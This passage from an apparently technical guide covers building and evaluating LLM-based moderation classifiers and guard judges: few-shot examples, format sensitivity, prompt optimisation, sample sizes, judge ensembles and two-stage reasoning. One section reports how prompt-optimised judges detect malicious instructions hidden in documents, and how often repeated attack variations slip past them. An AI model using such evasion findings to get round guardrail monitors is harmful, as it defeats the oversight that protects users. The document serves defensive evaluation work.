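7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 after every change of model, including the provider's own updates. If earlier test results influenced the prompt, the new test needs new items.

### Examples and detail in the policy

Worked examples can help even when the instructions are detailed. Çelebi and Penczynski gave four models the full human instructions for deciding whether a chat message contained a promise, then added 21 examples.

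| Model | Accuracy with instructions only | Accuracy with examples added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 74.2% | 88.2% |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 64.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 66.2% | 86.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 63.3% | 78.5% |

The same examples helped all four models, so the benefit did not depend on one model family. In two tasks about strategic thinking, examples raised GPT 5.4's score by less than three points. Those prompts had fewer examples per label, and GPT 5.4 already scored above 80% without examples.

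Reasoning improved accuracy less dependably. With full instructions and no examples, it changed GPT 5.4's accuracy by at most 1.2 points in the three tasks. In the promise task, it added 6.5 to 9.4 points for the other three models. An operator who switches to a smaller model should therefore repeat step 4.

Examples of harmful text work best when they resemble the text being judged. Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, used a broad definition of harm that included toxic posts, spam and negative sentiment. With 48 examples from standard datasets in its prompt, Llama 3 8B had an F1 of 88.7% on those datasets but only 79.5% on posts from the social network Mastodon. Using Mastodon posts as the examples, and giving a reason for each label, raised the Mastodon score to 87.5%. That result combines two changes, so it doesn't show how much each helped. Still, an operator has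 good reason to take examples from the service's own traffic. Those examples have to stay out of the test set, because the prompt already contains their labels.

Çelebi and Penczynski also suggest using paraphrases, as in step 3, to check whether the instructions are detailed enough. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues found that, across 132,000 prompt variants, prompts with higher average performance also varied less. This is partly arithmetic, because a prompt that is nearly always right has little room to vary. A stable classifier isn't necessarily accurate, since one that labelled every message "safe" would be perfectly stable.

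### Methods for reducing sensitivity to format

Some sensitivity to format usually remains after the operator has made the policy as clear as possible. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared methods for reducing it on eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, a few of them about harassment and racial stereotypes. They made ten formats for each task by varying capital letters, spacing, separators and the numbering of options, then measured the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

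| Method | How it works | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each label's average log-probability over a batch of items | Smaller spread for six of eight models, higher accuracy for all eight |
| Template ensemble | Averages the label probabilities from several formats | Smaller spread for four models, but lower accuracy |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalises answers that change when random tokens in the input change | Ranked last for quality of predictions, behind the baseline |
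| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Trains a small set of added parameters (LoRA) on the same content in many layouts | Much higher accuracy, but a smaller spread for only one model and a larger one for another |
| Fine-tuning with a consistency penalty | Also penalises different answers to different layouts | Larger spread and lower accuracy than fine-tuning on varied formats alone |

Batch calibration suits moderation badly, even though it looks like the best method. It assumes the labels are roughly balanced, so it raises the score of whichever label is rare. When Seleznyov and colleagues made 90% of the items in each task belong to one class, the method fell from second place to third, behind the ordinary prompt. Real traffic may be even less balanced, with 99% of items harmless. The method also did poorly when Liu and colleagues used it to calibrate guard models.

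Another method, which takes less compute, is to compare the probabilities of the allowed labels instead of letting the model write its answer. This made all eight models less sensitive to format. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats fell from 16 percentage points to 1.5, and typical accuracy rose from 55% to 66%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation fell from 5.5 points to 3, and accuracy stayed at 63%. Some of Gemma's gain probably came from right answers that had been marked wrong for their form, because the researchers counted a written answer as correct only if it matched the label exactly.

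Token probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. For GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, Seleznyov and colleagues instead ran each item in several formats and took a majority vote. On ten tasks, this lowered the average spread from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek, with almost no change in accuracy. One very bad format affects a vote less than an average, and such a format had lowered the template ensemble's accuracy. But voting over five formats takes five times as many model calls as using one. These tests also varied only the layout, so a vote over paraphrases of the policy might help more or less.

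Training a model to ignore the prompt's form has had limited success. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters on many wordings of each task. The simplest method, which put only one wording in each training batch, raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on its worst wording from 0.21 to 0.36. More elaborate methods rarely did better. With every method, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 40–57% of performance. The researchers started from models without instruction training, so the gap for a finished chat model may well be smaller.

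### Searching for a prompt automatically

An operator can also let a program write the prompt. In automatic prompt optimisation, a language model typically reads the classifier's mistakes and proposes a new prompt, and the program keeps the versions that score best. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) compared three such optimisers, ProTeGi, GEPA and MIPROv2, with its own method, CRISP. The table gives results for detecting malicious instructions hidden in documents.

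| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini: attacks missed | GPT-4o-mini: harmless flagged | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks missed | GPT-5.4-mini: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 60% | 10% | 38% | 7% |
| ProTeGi | 19% | 20% | 15% | 22% |
| GEPA | 33% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| MIPROv2 | 37% | 12% | 21% | 12% |
| CRISP, at most 20% missed | 11% | 14% | 14% | 15% |

An optimiser that helped one model did not always help the other. GEPA nearly halved the share of attacks that GPT-4o-mini missed, without adding false alarms, but GPT-5.4-mini missed slightly more attacks after GEPA than before. The researchers ran each optimiser separately for each judge, so the table doesn't show how a finished prompt would perform if an operator moved it to the other judge. The first row suggests that its performance could change, though, because the same starting prompt missed 60% of attacks with one model and 38%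 with the other.

In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) also optimised classifier prompts automatically, checking each revision on separate development data. They protected agents built on three different models, but the classifier was always Gemma 4 26B, so their results don't show whether its prompts would work with another classifier.

Jawad and colleagues set a limit on missed attacks, such as 20%, and look for the prompt that flags the fewest harmless items within that limit. Ordinary optimisers aim for the best average score instead. The simpler of their methods, CPS, writes 20 prompts using training data, then tests them on separate attacks and calculates an upper confidence bound on each prompt's miss rate. It keeps only the prompts whose bound is below the limit.

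Testing more prompts requires more attacks, because one of them may do well by luck. If a prompt misses none of $m$ attacks, CPS accepts it when

$$(1-\alpha)^m\le\frac{\delta}{N}$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit on misses, $\delta$ the accepted risk of a wrong guarantee and $N$ the number of prompts. With both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 10%, a single prompt needs 22 attacks without a miss, and each of 20 prompts needs 51. CPS found no acceptable prompt in four of 12 settings. CRISP, which uses the results of earlier checks to write better prompts, found one in all 12. Every accepted prompt stayed within its limit on the test items.

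The guarantee covers only new items of the same kind, judged by the same model, and not an attacker who keeps trying. When an attacker could submit up to 40 variations of each attack, at least one got past MIPROv2's prompt in 80% of cases. CRISP's prompt with a 10% limit let at most 7% through after 100 tries, but it also flagged 42% of harmless documents.

Optimised prompts need the paraphrase test as much as handwritten ones do. *Beyond Magic Words* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most optimisers reward accuracy on one exact wording and seldom check whether a paraphrase does as well. An operator who later rewords such a prompt could lose much of the gain in accuracy.

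### How many items a test needs

Suppose a classifier flags 10 of 1,000 harmless test items. Its measured FPR is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The table gives the interval for larger and smaller samples with the same measured rate.

| Harmless items | False alarms | 95% interval for the FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% |
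| 5,000 | 50 | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A 1% FPR measured on 1,000 items is therefore quite imprecise. For the earlier service with 99,000 harmless messages, it is compatible with anything from about 500 to 1,800 false alarms. Many published safety test sets have only a few hundred harmless items, so recall reported "at 1% FPR" on them may actually be recall at 0.3% or 2.5%.

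An operator who must keep the false positive rate below 1% should choose a threshold that flags less than 1% of the harmless items in the test sample. With 1,000 harmless items, a threshold that flags 10 of them will exceed 1% on new traffic about half the time. To be 95% confident of staying below 1%, the operator can let the threshold flag only four. With a larger sample, the operator can use a threshold that flags closer to 1% at the same confidence, which gives higher recall.

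Random traffic also contains some harmful messages. If 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 10,000 includes about 100. If they stay in the sample labelled harmless, even a perfect classifier will seem to have an FPR of 1%. Someone has to read the highest-scoring messages and remove the harmful ones before setting the threshold. Reading the top few hundred should normally be enough, because lower-scoring messages hardly affect a threshold this strict.

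Recall needs a large sample of harmful items too. With 200 harmful items and a recall of 80%, the 95% interval is roughly 74% to 85%. Comparing two prompts on the same items is more efficient, but a small difference is still hard to detect. If the prompts disagree on a share $d$ of the harmful items and their recall differs by $\Delta$, the number of harmful items needed for an 80% chance of a significant result is about

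$$n\approx 7.85\times\frac{d-\Delta^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If two prompts disagree on 10% of harmful items, detecting a two-point difference in recall takes about 1,950 harmful items, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 310. With 200 labelled harmful items, an operator can find out whether one prompt is much worse than another, but not which of two good prompts is slightly better.

### Combining judges

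Combining the verdicts of several judges can reduce errors, but only if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of items. A majority vote is wrong on only 2.8% if their mistakes are independent, but still on 10% if they all make the same mistakes. Real judges fall between these extremes. If half of each judge's mistakes are on items that all three get wrong, and the rest are independent, the vote is wrong on about 5.8%.

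The same applies to averaging scores. If the errors in $k$ judges' scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging three judges reduces the variance by only 20%, and adding more judges can never reduce it by more than 30%. Judges trained on similar text, or given the same unclear policy, probably have highly correlated errors. Running one model with several paraphrases of the prompt averages out the effect of wording but not the model's own misunderstandings.

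Le and colleagues tested every combination of two, three and four judges from a group of five. For each combination, a program compared a weighted average of the judges' scores with a threshold. They chose the weights and threshold using four fifths of the 929 items, tested them on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every fifth.

| Judges | Best combination | F1 | Combinations that beat their best part |
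|---|---|---|---|
| One | GPT-5.1 | 0.880 | – |
| Two | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | 0.896 | 4 of 10 |
| Three | The same two and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.901 | 2 of 10 |
| Four | The same three and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.899 | 0 of 5 |

Most combinations did worse than their "best part", meaning the better judge in a pair, the best pair in a trio, or the best trio in a set of four. The program could give an unhelpful judge almost no weight, but it set the weights using only the items it learned from, and those weights evidently worked less well on new items. Each additional judge adds another weight to fit, and there were only about 127 attacks to learn from in each round.

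The best pair's gain is also small in absolute terms. The increase from 0.880 to 0.896 amounts to about four or five more detected attacks out of 159, and this pair was the best of ten. A second judge is worth trying, but this result doesn't give good reason to expect an improvement.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, studied juries of judges that decide by majority vote. Each judge decided which of two replies was safer, and superficial features often influenced the choice. When the replies were identical except for an apology added at the start of one, GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the apologetic one safer.

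The researchers tried a jury of larger models, a jury of smaller ones, and a hand-picked jury of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They included Claude and Llama partly because one tended to favour the first reply it read and the other the second, so their biases might cancel out. All three juries agreed with human labels about as well as the best single judge, or better, and the hand-picked jury was the most robust.

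Apologies and the order of the replies still affected the hand-picked jury, seemingly because two of its three judges leaned the same way. In the test with otherwise identical replies, Llama favoured the apologetic one by 66 percentage points and Claude by 46, while Command R Plus was almost neutral. The researchers picked the jurors using results from the same dataset they tested the jury on, so its advantage may be smaller on new texts.

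### Reasoning only about uncertain items

A two-stage design can limit the extra compute that reasoning requires. The classifier first gives a verdict and a score without reasoning. The service lets low-scoring messages through, flags high-scoring ones, and runs a second prompt with reasoning only for those in the middle. The following example uses invented numbers for 100,000 messages, 1,000 of which are harmful.

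| Direct score | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | What the service does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 400 | 200 | Flags them |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 450 | 9,000 | Asks for reasoning |
| Below 0.1 | 150 | 89,800 | Lets them through |

If $c_d$ is the cost of a direct verdict, $c_r$ the cost of a reasoned one and $q$ the share of messages in the middle, the average cost per message is

$$c_d+q\,c_r$$

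Here $q$ is 9.45%. If a direct verdict takes 1 unit and a reasoned one takes 20, the average per input is about 2.9 units instead of 20. If reasoning takes 100 units, close to Na's rough ratio between a reasoning guard and a small classifier, the average is about 10.5.

Suppose the reasoned verdict flags 80% of the harmful messages in the middle group and 6% of the harmless ones. The whole system then catches 760 of the 1,000 harmful messages and raises 740 false alarms, an FPR of 0.75%. Confident mistakes caused by reasoning do less damage here because nine out of ten harmless messages never reach the second stage. But the margin is thin, since the overall FPR would be 1.1% if reasoning flagged 10% of the harmless messages in the middle group instead of 6%. Messages in this group are harder than average, so the operator has to measure both stages on them and can't rely on the reasoning prompt's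 FPR for ordinary traffic.

No published study seems to have measured this design on harmful text, but there is evidence on parts of it. Hu's results for Gemma 2 9B show that direct scores can pick out many of the likely mistakes. The model's error rate was 8.4% on the half of the items where it was more confident, which implies about 26% on the other half. Nearly a quarter of all its mistakes were still in the confident half, so a second stage limited to the other half would not have corrected them.

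Using two stages could also save a lot of time. With the times that Ferrao and colleagues measured for their small classifiers, the average would fall from 25.3 milliseconds to about 7.1. With DeepSeek-V3.1's times in Dong and colleagues' tests, it would fall from 70 seconds to about 16, but users whose messages were in the middle group would wait nearly 80 seconds.

### What to report about a classifier

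A reader can't repeat or interpret a test without knowing exactly what the researchers ran. A report on a classifier should state:

- the full classifier prompt, including the system prompt, the examples and any constraint on the output
- the exact model version and the date of the test
- the settings, including temperature, thinking mode, reasoning effort and the number of runs
- how it counts outputs without a verdict, and how many there were among harmful and harmless items
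- the range of results across paraphrases
- recall at a fixed FPR, with confidence intervals and the source of the harmless items

Zhang recommends publishing the judge model and its exact prompt, and suggests that benchmarks could also report the range of scores across several wordings of the prompt. Zhang leaves open whether these ranges make benchmarks more useful, but they would at least show when the gap between two models' scores is smaller than the effect of rewording the judge's prompt.

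Such a report can be short, as in this invented example, which would accompany the prompt, model version and settings: "We set the threshold for a 1% FPR on 10,000 harmless messages from our own service. On separate test items, the FPR was 0.9% (95% interval 0.7% to 1.1%) and recall was 62% (58% to 66%). Across five paraphrases, each with its own threshold, recall ranged from 55% to 64%. We counted unreadable outputs as unsafe. They made up 0.4% of outputs for harmful items and 0.2% for harmless ones."
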